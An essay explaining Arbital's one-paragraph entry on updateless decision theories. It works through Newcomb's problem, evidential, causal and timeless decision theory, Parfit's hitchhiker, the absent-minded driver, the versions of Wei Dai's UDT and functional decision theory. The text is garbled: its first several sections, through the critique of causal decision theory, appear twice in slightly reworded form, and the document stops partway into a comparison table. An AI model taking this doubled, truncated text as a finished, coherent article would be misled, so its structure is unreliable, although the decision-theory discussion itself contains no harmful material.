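# The Arbital entry on updateless decision theories

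## What the entry says and what it takes for granted

An updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice in which an agent picks a policy, a plan that assigns an action to everything it might observe, and then takes the action assigned to what it actually observes. In the more familiar order, the agent observes first, revises its beliefs, and then chooses the best act. Both orders lead to the same behaviour in ordinary life, but they can lead to different behaviour when somebody has predicted the agent, or when other agents reason so much like it that their choices correlate with its own. A small group of researchers, mostly computer scientists, worked out theories of this kind from 2009 onwards.

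Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* summarizes the idea in one paragraph of about 150 words. Arbital was an online encyclopedia devoted mainly to AI alignment and mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who conceived the site and wrote much of it, last edited the paragraph on 5 August 2016. The entry sits under *Logical decision theories*, the root page for a family of theories that share the rule that an agent should decide as though it determines the "logical output" of its own decision algorithm.

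### One paragraph, many claims

The entry defines updateless theories as those that "maximize over policies" instead of updating beliefs on sense inputs and then selecting an action. Yudkowsky writes that the two methods yield identical policies in "normal problems" but may differ on some Newcomblike problems, where an agent's choice is correlated with something it does not physically cause.

The entry then gives three examples of how an updateless agent behaves. It refuses bad bargains in the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. It resists simple forms of blackmail. It is also "Counterfactually Muggable", meaning that it pays someone after losing a coin toss if that person would have rewarded a willing payer had the coin landed the other way.

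The paragraph then defines which problems are a fair test of a theory. For an updateless theory, a problem is fair when the payoff depends on how the agent would behave given any sense input. Fewer problems are fair for an updateful version of timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's earlier theory, because the payoff may depend only on how the agent behaves given the inputs it actually got. The last sentence names Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov as coinventors.

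The entry gives no argument for any of this. It also has no formulas or worked examples, though both appear elsewhere on the site. It omits Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard illustration in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller will really pay $1,000 on reaching town, and functional decision theory, the version of logical decision theory that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in a 2017 paper. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* covers both. It describes functional decision theory as "updateless" because it chooses policies, but refers the reader to "the longer articles" for the reasons behind that feature.

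Arbital seems never to have had a longer article on updatelessness. The same reading list ends the introduction for philosophers, *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* and *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*. One item on it is a piece on updateless decision theory and "how to not go into infinite loops". Three other items list that piece as required reading, including a history of who invented what. A drafting note below the list is a reminder to "actually start filling out the redlinks", which are links to pages that do not exist yet.

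Nobody appears to have filled in the entry. In August 2026 the copy on LessWrong, the discussion forum that now hosts Arbital's pages, still opened with the 2016 paragraph. A note on the imported landing page for Arbital's guide to logical decision theory describes the guide as work in progress that "didn't lead anywhere". LessWrong has its own longer article, *Updateless decision theory*, which lists the Arbital entry among its external links.

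The site's history helps explain the gap. Alexei Andreev, who programmed Arbital to Yudkowsky's design, recalls in *Arbital postmortem* (2018) that work began in January 2015 and that the team turned to mathematics in the spring of 2016. In August 2016, the month of the entry's last edit, the company raised $300,000. Around the same time, the team realised the project was going badly. At the site's height, about a dozen regulars were writing a few pages a week. The project ended in 2017. In February 2025 the LessWrong team announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that it had moved the public pages to the forum with help from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published much of Yudkowsky's research.

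So the paragraph is a stub, and it assumes a good deal of background. Most of that background concerns one puzzle about two boxes.

### Newcomb's problem

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a rational agent maximises expected utility. For each available act $a$, take every possible outcome $o$, multiply its value $U(o)$ by its probability if you do $a$, and add up the results:

$$\mathbb E[U \mid a] = \sum_{o} U(o)\cdot P(o \text{ if } a)$$

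The rule is then to do the act with the highest total. The rival theories disagree about the right way to calculate how probable an outcome is if you do $a$.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that revealed this, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Arbital's version, an alien called Omega offers you two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. You may take both boxes or only B. Omega has already predicted your choice and has put $1,000,000 in B if and only if it predicted that you would take only B. It has played this game 73 times without a mistake, and it has now left.

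| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking only box B is that people who do so go home with a million dollars, while people who take both go home with a thousand.

The argument for taking both boxes is that nothing you do now can change what is in B. In either column of the table, taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, adds a friend who can see into B from behind but cannot signal to you. Whatever she sees, she knows you would gain by taking both.

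Two-boxers have an answer when asked why they are not rich. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Arbital quotes at length, imagines a two-boxer named Rachel who freely admits that she wishes she were a one-boxer. Joyce argues that she is wishing for the options one-boxers get, and that she can do so without thinking they choose well. Arbital's summary is a little unfair to this position because it says that one-boxers only seem to win. A reader commenting on LessWrong's *Logical decision theories* pointed out that in David Lewis's version of the argument one-boxers really do win, because Omega has rewarded an irrational disposition in advance.

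### Two standard theories and their troubles

In evidential decision theory (EDT), "if I do $a$" means "if I learn that I have done $a$", so an evidential agent asks how probable each outcome would be given that information. Suppose Omega is right 999 times in 1,000. If you learn that you took only B, the probability that B is full is 99.9%, so taking only B has an expected value of $999,000. If you learn that you took both boxes, the probability that B holds the million is 0.1%, so taking both has an expected value of $2,000, including the guaranteed $1,000. The evidential agent therefore takes only B, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than about 50.05% of the time.

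In causal decision theory (CDT), "if" refers to physical consequences. A CDT agent holds fixed everything its act cannot influence, including the contents of B. If it thinks B is full with probability $q$, it values taking only B at $q \times \$1{,}000{,}000$ and taking both boxes at $1,000 more, so it takes both whatever $q$ is.

EDT looks better on these numbers alone, but a second case counts against it. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people like chewing gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum itself lowers the risk of death. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of abstainers, and among non-carriers the figures are 8% and 11%. But most chewers carry the gene, so chewers as a group die far more often than abstainers. Deciding to chew is therefore evidence that you carry the gene, so a simple evidential agent abstains and loses the protection,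 while a causal agent chews.

Evidential theorists can reply that you already feel your liking for gum, so your choice tells you nothing more about the gene. The same LessWrong comments make this point about a similar Arbital example involving cats and a parasite. Yudkowsky also mentions this reply, usually called the "tickle defense", and notes that its proponents think it leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If they are right, the defense rescues EDT in the gum case but makes it miss out on the million in Newcomb's problem.

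Arbital describes the evidential formula as "almost universally agreed to be wrong", which is too strong. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats EDT and CDT as two viable approaches, and under both, agents should maximise expected utility.

CDT has its own problems. Suppose B has been full in 63 of the last 100 games, and the causal agent, not yet knowing what it will do, assigns a 63% probability to B being full. Yudkowsky adds a third button, which takes both boxes and also places a $100 bet that pays five to one if B is full. The agent's 63% estimate makes the bet look favorable. But Omega has predicted that an agent who presses this button will take both boxes, so B is empty and the agent loses the $100.

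The obvious repair is to let the agent notice which way it is leaning and revise its probabilities before it acts. That works here but fails in Death in Damascus. In this problem, Death will meet a man tomorrow in whichever city it has reliably predicted he will be. If he leans towards fleeing to Aleppo, he has evidence that Death is waiting there, so he would rather stay in Damascus. Once he leans towards Damascus, the same reasoning sends him back to Aleppo. This is presumably the infinite loop that the unwritten article was supposed to explain how to avoid. Some causal theorists let the man toss a coin, which stops the loop. But when he chooses, he then gives himself a 50% chance of survival, even though Death is supposed to know how the coin will land.

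The causal agent's earlier and later selves also conflict. In Arbital's example, before Omega makes its prediction, the agent would pay $100 for an assistant who threatens to shoot it if it takes both boxes. After Omega has left, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even though it believes that Omega foresaw this and left B empty.

Yudkowsky uses this oddity to answer Nozick's question to one-boxers about what makes Newcomb's problem different from cases like the gum. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent has a reason to bind itself in advance, because doing so would lead Omega to fill the box. Nobody has a reason to resolve in advance not to chew gum, because the resolution wouldn't remove the gene. I don't see how a two-boxer could deny this difference, but they could deny that it matters by holding that it is rational to take both boxes now even though it was rational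 to bind yourself earlier. Arbital grants that a committed causal agent would not be persuaded.

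## What the entry says and what it takes for granted

An updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice in which an agent first chooses a policy, which assigns an action to everything the agent might observe, and then takes the action assigned to what it does observe. More familiar theories have the agent observe first, revise its beliefs, and then choose the best act. In ordinary life both approaches lead to the same behaviour. They can differ when somebody has predicted what the agent will do, or when other agents reason so much like it that their choices correlate with its own. A small group of researchers, mostly computer scientists, developed theories of this kind from 2009 onwards.

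Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* summarizes the idea in one paragraph of about 150 words. Arbital was an online encyclopedia devoted mainly to AI alignment and mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who conceived the site and wrote a large part of it, last edited the paragraph on 5 August 2016. The entry sits under Arbital's *Logical decision theories*, the root page for a family of theories that share the rule that an agent should decide as though it determines the "logical output" of its own decision algorithm.

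### One paragraph, many claims

The entry defines updateless decision theories as those that "maximize over policies" instead of updating beliefs on sense inputs and then selecting an action. Yudkowsky writes that the two methods yield identical policies in "normal problems" but may differ on some Newcomblike problems, where an agent's choice correlates with something it does not physically cause.

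The entry then gives three examples of how an updateless agent behaves. It refuses bad bargains in the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. It resists simple forms of blackmail. It is also "Counterfactually Muggable", which means that after losing a coin toss it pays the person asking for money, if that person would have rewarded it for being an agent that pays had the coin landed the other way.

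Yudkowsky then discusses which problems test a theory fairly. For an updateless theory, a problem is fair when the payoff depends on how the agent would behave given any sense input. Fewer problems are fair for an updateful version of timeless decision theory (TDT), his own earlier theory, because the payoff may depend only on how the agent behaves given the inputs it actually got. The entry's last sentence names Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov as coinventors.

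The paragraph gives no argument for any of this. It has no formula or worked example, though both exist elsewhere on the site. It leaves out Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard illustration in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller will really pay $1,000 on reaching town. It also leaves out functional decision theory, the version of logical decision theory that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in a 2017 paper. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* covers both. It describes functional decision theory as "updateless" because it chooses policies, but refers the reader to "the longer articles" for the reasons behind that feature.

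There seems to have been no longer article on updatelessness. The introduction for philosophers ends with the same reading list as *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* and *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*. The list includes a piece on updateless decision theory and "how to not go into infinite loops". Three other items, including a history of who invented what, have that piece as a prerequisite. A drafting note below the list is a reminder to "actually start filling out the redlinks", which are links to pages that do not exist yet.

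Nobody appears to have filled in the entry. In August 2026 the copy on LessWrong, the discussion forum that now hosts Arbital's pages, still opened with the 2016 paragraph. A note on the imported landing page for Arbital's guide to logical decision theory describes the guide as work in progress that "didn't lead anywhere". LessWrong also has a longer article called *Updateless decision theory*, but that is the forum's own page, which lists the Arbital entry among its external links.

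The site's history helps explain the gap. Alexei Andreev, who programmed Arbital to Yudkowsky's design, recalls in *Arbital postmortem* (2018) that work began in January 2015 and the team turned to mathematics in the spring of 2016. In August 2016, the month of the entry's last edit, the company raised $300,000, but around the same time the team realised the project was going badly. At its height, about a dozen regulars wrote a few pages a week. The project ended in 2017. In February 2025 the LessWrong team announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that it had moved the public pages to the forum, with help from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had published Yudkowsky's main paper on TDT.

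So the paragraph is a stub, and it assumes a good deal of background. Most of that background concerns one puzzle about two boxes.

### Newcomb's problem

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a rational agent maximises expected utility. For each available act $a$, take every possible outcome $o$, multiply its value $U(o)$ by its probability if you do $a$, and add up the results:

$$\mathbb E[U \mid a] = \sum_{o} U(o)\cdot P(o \text{ if } a)$$

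The agent then chooses the act with the highest total. But there is more than one way to calculate how probable an outcome is if the agent does $a$, and the rival theories differ over which is right.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that revealed this, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969. In Arbital's telling, an alien called Omega offers you two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and Box B is opaque. You may take B alone or take both. Omega has already predicted your choice and put $1,000,000 in B if and only if it predicted you would take B alone. It has played this game 73 times, predicting correctly every time, and it has now left.

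| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking only box B is that people who did so left with a million dollars, while people who took both boxes left with a thousand.

The argument for taking both boxes is that nothing you do now can change what is in B. In either column of the table, taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines a friend who can see into B from behind but cannot signal to you. Whatever she sees, she knows that you would get more by taking both boxes than by taking only B.

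Two-boxers also have an answer when asked why they are not rich. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Arbital quotes at length, imagines a two-boxer named Rachel who admits that she wishes she were the other type. Joyce argues that she is wishing for the options the other type gets, and need not think the other type chooses well. Arbital summarizes the two-boxers' position a little unfairly, as the view that one-boxers only seem to win. A commenter on LessWrong's *Logical decision theories* pointed out that in David Lewis's version of the argument, one-boxers really do win, because the set-up rewards an irrational disposition in advance.

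### Two standard theories and their troubles

Evidential decision theory (EDT) interprets "if I do $a$" as "if I learn that I have done $a$", and an evidential agent judges an act by how probable each outcome would be given that information. If Omega is right 999 times in 1,000, learning that you took only box B makes it 99.9% likely that the box is full, so that act is worth $999,000 on average. Learning that you took both boxes leaves a 0.1% chance of the million, so that act is worth $2,000 on average, including the guaranteed $1,000. The evidential agent therefore takes only box B, and would do the same with any predictor that is right more than about 50.05% of the time.

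In causal decision theory (CDT), "if" refers to physical consequences. A CDT agent holds fixed everything its act cannot influence, including the contents of B. If it thinks B is full with probability $q$, taking only B is worth $q \times \$1{,}000{,}000$ and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both whatever $q$ is.

EDT looks better if we count only the money, but a second case counts against it. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people like chewing gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, which chewing gum helps prevent. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of abstainers. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Since most chewers carry the gene, chewers as a group die far more often. Deciding to chew is therefore evidence that you carry the gene, so a simple evidential agent abstains and loses the protection, while a causal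 agent chews.

Evidential theorists can reply that you already feel your own liking for gum, so your choice tells you nothing more about the gene. One of the LessWrong comments makes this point about a similar Arbital example involving cats and a parasite. Yudkowsky also mentions this reply, usually called the "tickle defense", and notes that its own proponents think it leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If they are right, the defense lets EDT get the gum case right but miss out on the million in Newcomb's problem.

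Arbital describes the evidential formula as "almost universally agreed to be wrong", which is too strong. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents evidential and causal decision theory as two approaches to rational choice that both tell agents to maximise expected utility.

CDT has problems too. Suppose B has been full in 63 of the last 100 games, and the causal agent, not yet knowing what it will do, takes 63% as the probability that B is full. Yudkowsky adds a third button, which takes both boxes and also places a $100 bet that pays 5-for-1 if B is full. At 63%, the agent expects the bet to make money. But Omega has predicted that an agent who presses this button will take both boxes, so B is empty and the agent loses the $100.

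The obvious repair is to let the agent notice which way it is leaning and revise its probabilities before it acts. That works here, but it fails in the Death in Damascus problem. Death will meet a man tomorrow in whichever city it has reliably predicted he will be in. If he leans towards fleeing to Aleppo, he has evidence that Death is waiting in Aleppo, and he would rather stay in Damascus. Once he leans towards Damascus, the same reasoning sends him back to Aleppo. This is presumably the sort of infinite loop the unwritten article was going to deal with. Some causal theorists let the man toss a coin, which stops the loop. But at the moment of choosing he gives himself a 50% chance of survival, although by assumption Death knows how the coin will land.

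The causal agent's earlier and later selves also conflict. In Arbital's example, before Omega makes its prediction, the agent would pay $100 for an assistant who threatens to shoot it if it takes both boxes. After Omega has left, it would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even though it believes Omega foresaw this and left B empty.

Yudkowsky uses a milder form of this oddity to answer Nozick's question to one-boxers about how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the gum. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent has a reason to commit in advance to taking one box, because Omega would then fill it, whereas nobody has a reason to resolve in advance not to chew gum, because a resolution can't remove a gene. This difference is real, but a two-boxer can still deny that it matters and say that it was rational to commit yesterday and is rational to take both boxes today. Arbital grants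 that the difference would not persuade a pure causal agent.

### Choosing the output of an algorithm

TDT is Yudkowsky's attempt at a theory that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and still chews the gum in the chewing-gum problem. He starts with how Omega could predict someone's choice. Suppose it predicts what a man called Andy will do by running an exact simulation of him. The same computation then runs in the simulation and in Andy's head, so it must give the same answer in both, just as two working calculators must both give 669,186 for 678 × 987. A causal agent who imagines taking one box while the prediction stays at "two" is imagining that the same computation gives two different answers.

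In TDT, "if" therefore means "if my algorithm returned $a$". The agent draws a causal diagram in which a single node represents the output of its computation, with arrows to both the prediction and its own act. It sets that node to each possible output in turn, traces the effects, and returns the output with the best result. If the node is set to "only B", Omega has predicted one box, B is full, and Andy collects $1,000,000. If it is set to "both", he collects $1,000, so a TDT agent takes only B. In the gum case, no arrow runs from the computation to the gene, so changing the output doesn't change the gene. Chewing helps whether or not the agent has the gene, so a TDT agent chews.

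Omega can predict Andy's choice without copying him neuron by neuron, just as the young Gauss knew that the numbers from 1 to 100 sum to 5,050 without adding them one at a time. It could ignore details such as the colour of Andy's walls. For a predictor that sometimes errs, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it, which he calls "somewhat ad-hoc".

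Yudkowsky has a causal theorist and a timeless theorist each propose an experiment to decide between their theories. The causal theorist suggests letting some force that Omega did not foresee press the one-box button for a habitual two-boxer. The box will be empty, as CDT predicted. The timeless theorist suggests choosing one box for once and looking inside. Yudkowsky concedes that neither side can refute the other this way, because they disagree about the consequences of decisions that nobody made.

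All logical decision theories, including TDT, share a central unsolved problem. A given algorithm on a given input has only one output, so asking what would follow from any other output means reasoning about a logical impossibility. According to Arbital's introductions, nobody has a general method for doing this. TDT avoids needing one because someone gives the agent a finished diagram, but it is unclear whether such diagrams can represent anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places.

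None of these answers has required choosing a policy. In Newcomb's problem, Andy sees nothing beforehand that tells him what Omega predicted, so it makes no difference whether he updates before choosing. Updating does matter if box B is transparent and Omega fills it only for someone who would leave box A behind on seeing the million. An evidential agent who sees the million would then take both boxes, as a causal agent would, because leaving the $1,000 behind would no longer be evidence of anything good. Omega foresees this, so neither agent ever sees the million.

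## Choosing a policy instead of updating

A transparent box gives the agent something to see before it chooses, so a theory has to settle what the agent should do with the information. Write $s$ for an observation and $a$ for an act. An updateful agent takes the act that is best by the beliefs it holds after seeing $s$:

$$a^*(s)=\underset{a}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb E[U\mid s,a]$$

Here "arg max" means "whichever option makes the following quantity largest". An updateless agent compares policies instead. Write $\pi(s)$ for the act that policy $\pi$ assigns to $s$. With two possible observations and two possible acts, there are four policies. The agent finds

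$$\pi^*=\underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb E[U\mid \pi]$$

using its prior, the probabilities it held before it observed anything. When it then sees $s$, it does $\pi^*(s)$. Causal, evidential and logical theorists would each read these formulas in their own way, and any of them could adopt either procedure.

### When the two methods agree

Yudkowsky doesn't say which problems count as the "normal" ones, where the two methods agree. One sufficient condition is easy to state. Suppose the chance of each observation depends only on the world, and what happens after $s$ depends only on the world and on the act taken at $s$. Expected utility is then a sum with one term per observation:

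$$\mathbb E[U\mid\pi]=\sum_s P(s)\cdot \mathbb E[U\mid s,\pi(s)]$$

Each planned act appears in exactly one term, so the agent can choose the acts separately. Multiplying a term by a positive $P(s)$ doesn't change which act makes it largest, and an updateful agent would choose that same act on seeing $s$. The two methods can differ only where acts tie or where $P(s)$ is zero, because an impossible observation adds nothing to the sum, whatever act the policy assigns to it.

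Wei Dai gives an example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the 2009 post that introduced updateless decision theory (UDT). An urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them out one by one, and before each draw an AI states a probability $p$ that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Its forecasts don't affect the draws, so a policy's expected score is a sum with one term for each possible history of draws. If a fraction $r$ of the remaining balls is red, that term is proportional to $r\log p+(1-r)\log(1-p)$, which is largest when $p=r$. The best policy gives red a probability of 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same forecasts.

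Without the two assumptions, the sum becomes

$$\mathbb E[U\mid\pi]=\sum_s P(s\mid\pi)\cdot \mathbb E[U\mid s,\pi]$$

and there are two ways for the methods to part. The policy may affect which observations occur, so that $P(s\mid\pi)$ varies with $\pi$. Or an act planned for one observation may affect the payoff under another, perhaps because someone has predicted it. An agent that has already updated on $s$ looks only at what its act does from there.

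Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that policy selection does better when the methods differ. Updating is itself one policy among many, so an agent that searches all the policies can always imitate an updateful agent, but not the other way round. This argument is sound as long as we judge policies by the agent's prior beliefs. The updateful act can still look better by the beliefs an agent holds after observing, as it does for a traveller who has reached safety.

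### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Arbital's version of *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver is Paul Ekman, who has spent his life studying facial expressions. He and the stranded traveller are both perfectly selfish. He asks whether she can honestly say that she will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine in town, and he drives her there only if he thinks she will pay.

Suppose survival is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller and death is worth $0, and the driver reads her correctly with probability $q$. If her policy is to pay, she reaches town with probability $q$ and then pays $1,000. If her policy is to refuse, she reaches town only if he misreads her, which happens with probability $1-q$.

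$$\text{pay: } 999{,}000\,q \qquad\qquad \text{refuse: } 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-q)$$

Paying is the better policy once the driver's accuracy $q$ exceeds 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.5003, so he only needs to predict slightly better than a coin flip. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set his accuracy at 99% in *Functional Decision Theory*. At that level, paying has an expected value of $989,010, compared with $10,000 for refusing.

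An updateful causal agent who reaches town knows that nothing it does now can put it back in the desert. It compares $999,000 for paying with $1,000,000 for refusing, and refuses. An evidential agent also refuses, because it already knows it is in town and paying would give it no further evidence of being rescued. Both agents can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

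Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the transparent version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with a full box in place of the rescue. They think people's intuitions differ because dying in the desert is vivid, and because refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life.

A less drastic change than updatelessness also solves the hitchhiker problem. Arbital's introduction for philosophers notes that it is enough to optimize the one output "what I do in the city". A TDT agent in the city imagines its algorithm returning "refuse" there. The driver's prediction depends on the same output, so in the imagined case the agent died in the desert. The agent therefore pays, without comparing whole policies.

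The shortcut is less reliable when the driver can make mistakes and the agent updates on its arrival. An agent already convinced that it refuses to pay would take its arrival as proof that the driver had misread it. It would then reason that a driver who misreads people would have abandoned an agent who pays, so it would be glad to refuse. Comparing the two policies using the prior avoids this error, because the probability of a misreading stays at $1-q$.

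### The absent-minded driver

A road has two identical intersections, and a driver wants to turn off at the second but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Although no one predicts the driver's choices, Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* treats this as a Newcomblike problem because his two decisions are correlated, purely through his bad memory.

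His only observation is "an intersection", so his policy is a single number, the probability $p$ of continuing. Its expected value is

$$0\,(1-p)+4\,p(1-p)+1\,p^2=4p-3p^2$$

The slope of this curve is $4-6p$, which is zero at $p=2/3$. Continuing with probability 2/3 yields 4/3 on average, compared with 1 for always continuing and 0 for always turning off.

The trouble starts if the driver stops at an intersection and asks where he is. Suppose he believes that he continues with probability $q$. He always meets the first intersection and meets the second with probability $q$, so the odds are 1 to $q$. At $q=2/3$ that gives a 2/5 chance that this is the second intersection (Arbital's page has 3/5, a slip, since its own odds are 3 to 2). Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who introduced the problem in 1997, let him hold those odds fixed and choose a new $p$ for the rest of the trip:

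$$\frac{1}{1+q}\,(4p-3p^2)+\frac{q}{1+q}\,(4-3p)$$

This is largest at $p=(4-3q)/6$. The driver's choice matches his belief about himself only when $p$ and $q$ are both 4/9, and that policy is worth about 1.19. He misses the best plan because he treats his chance of having reached the second intersection as independent of how he decides at intersections.

Letting the odds vary with $p$ doesn't fix the calculation. The optimal probability of continuing then comes out at about 53%, because the calculation double-counts every trip that reaches the second intersection, although each trip has only one payoff.

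Robert Aumann and two colleagues answered Piccione and Rubinstein in the same journal. They held the decision at the other intersection fixed as well. If the driver expects to continue less than two thirds of the time, he now does best to continue for certain, and if he expects to continue more often, he does best to turn off. At exactly 2/3 every choice looks equally good, and they took this to be the answer. So a causal theorist can reach 2/3, but only with a rule that the driver should adopt the one policy that leaves him indifferent, whereas the updateless driver reaches it by choosing the policy with the highest expected payoff.

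### Arbital's formula

Arbital's introduction for philosophers gives a formula for the updateless rule. In slightly simpler notation, it comes to this:

$$\mathsf Q(s)=\pi^*(s),\qquad \pi^*=\underset{\pi\in\Pi}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{o} U(o)\cdot P\big([\mathsf Q=\pi]\triangleright o\big)$$

$\mathsf Q$ is the agent's decision algorithm, the whole calculation it is now running, and $s$ is its sense data. $\Pi$ is the set of available policies, $o$ is a possible outcome, and $U(o)$ is its value. The expression in square brackets is the sentence "the output of $\mathsf Q$ is $\pi$". The triangle stands for logical conditioning, so the last factor is the probability of $o$ supposing that this sentence is true. The right-hand equation picks the policy without using $s$, and the left-hand equation then applies that policy to $s$ to get the act.

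For the hitchhiker, the sum equals the values worked out above, $999{,}000\,q$ for "pay in town" and $1{,}000{,}000\,(1-q)$ for "refuse in town". We could calculate those values because the story specifies how the driver's prediction depends on the traveller's policy. The triangle is supposed to specify this kind of dependence in every problem, and how to define it is an unsolved problem for all logical decision theories.

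Ordinary conditional probability doesn't work here. To find the probability of an outcome given that $\mathsf Q$ outputs some policy, you divide by the probability that $\mathsf Q$ outputs that policy. If the agent is certain of all logical facts, that probability is zero for every policy except the one $\mathsf Q$ actually outputs, so the division is undefined for all the others.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an attempt that uses proofs in place of probabilities. The procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it looks for a policy for which "if the algorithm outputs this policy, this outcome follows" is provable in arithmetic, and it returns the first such policy it finds. Suppose the driver predicts what the hitchhiker will do by running her algorithm. The best outcome is a free ride, but no policy provably leads to it. The next best is a ride for $1,000, which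 provably follows from "pay", so the procedure returns "pay".

The same procedure can go badly wrong when it evaluates a simpler program. For example, suppose a program always outputs "Low" when "High", "Medium" and "Low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. One can prove in arithmetic that the program never outputs "Medium". In standard logic a false supposition implies anything, so one can also prove that if the program outputs "Medium", the payoff is 3. The procedure may then recommend "Medium".

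The procedure avoids this problem when it evaluates itself. If it proved that it would not choose some policy, the same quirk would make it choose that policy and contradict the proof, so if arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists. But the procedure still needs unlimited computing power and cannot handle outcomes that are merely probable.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill says it isn't clear what the required probability means, and cites an argument that no such probability function can exist, because any probability function must assign probability 1 to every logical truth. Wolfgang Schwarz asks why an agent would suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses $a$ in this problem", which is true of some agents and false of others. Arbital's introduction partly answers him by assuming that $\mathsf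 Q$ knows its own source code. An agent that knows which algorithm it is can't treat its output as an open fact about its character. The introduction describes removing that assumption as an open problem, so Schwarz's proposal may suit human beings better than the formula does.

### Two versions of UDT

Dai published his theory on LessWrong on 13 August 2009. He wrote that there seemed "little hope" of Yudkowsky publishing TDT soon, so he had combined ideas from the forum with a few of his own. In his theory, an agent with source code $S$ receives an input $X$, which contains all its memories and sense data, and must return an output $Y$. The agent cares about a list of programs, each describing a way the universe might be, and some of these programs run $S$. For each possible $Y$, a "mathematical intuition" module estimates how the programs would run if $S$ returned $Y$ on input $X$. The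 agent returns the $Y$ with the highest expected utility.

The algorithm has no updating step. If a program never runs $S$ on input $X$, and nothing in it depends logically on what $S$ would return, the agent can ignore that program because the choice of $Y$ makes no difference there. The agent still has to consider a program where $S$ never receives $X$ but somebody predicts its response to $X$.

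This first version, later called UDT 1.0, chose an output only for the one input it had received, instead of comparing policies. Dai had assumed that these separate choices would produce the best overall policy. In February 2010 he reported a counterexample, which he restates in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* (2019). In it, Omega tells you that it has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and chooses A or B. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

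Copy 1 considers what follows if $S$ returns A on input 1. The payoff also depends on what $S$ returns on input 2, which is a separate fact. If copy 1 thinks A and B are equally likely on input 2, each of its own options has an expected value of $5, and copy 2 faces the same tie. If both copies break ties alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing. The algorithm would work if copy 1 assumed that copy 2 picks B and copy 2 assumed that copy 1 picks A, but the theory doesn't supply those assumptions.

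UDT 1.1 compares all four policies before using its input. Two of these policies have the copies make different choices. Both copies run the same search and choose the same policy, say "A if 1, B if 2", and each then uses its own number to find its choice. Dai's 2019 post describes a further version, UDT2, which seems to solve the problem without a built-in instruction to ignore the input until the end.

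LessWrong's article on the theory describes a variant in which coordination fails even though there is no tie to break. An agent sees how a coin landed and chooses $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the other side of the coin, chooses differently. A UDT 1.0 agent will take $10 if it thinks the simulation is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. UDT 1.1 compares policies and takes $20 whichever way the coin lands.

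The entry's definition, "maximize over policies", therefore fits the theory of 2010 better than the theory of 2009.

### Functional decision theory and the question of credit

Arbital presents the formula for $\mathsf Q$ as functional decision theory (FDT). The 2017 paper is less straightforward, because its main equation compares acts:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb E\big[V\mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)\big]$$

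Here $P$ is the agent's probability distribution, $x$ is what it has observed, and $V$ is utility. $G$ is a diagram of what depends on what, given in advance so that the agent doesn't have to define logical conditioning, and "do" means setting a node of that diagram directly. The agent uses $x$ only to determine which node to set, namely the output of its algorithm on input $x$, and doesn't condition on $x$. UDT 1.0 treats observations this way.

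In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT chooses among policies, and that this matters in certain problems with several agents but makes no difference in the paper. According to an older version of LessWrong's article, FDT lacks the repair made in UDT 1.1. That is true of the printed equation but not of the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

| Theory | Conditions on the observation? | Compares |
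|---|---|---|
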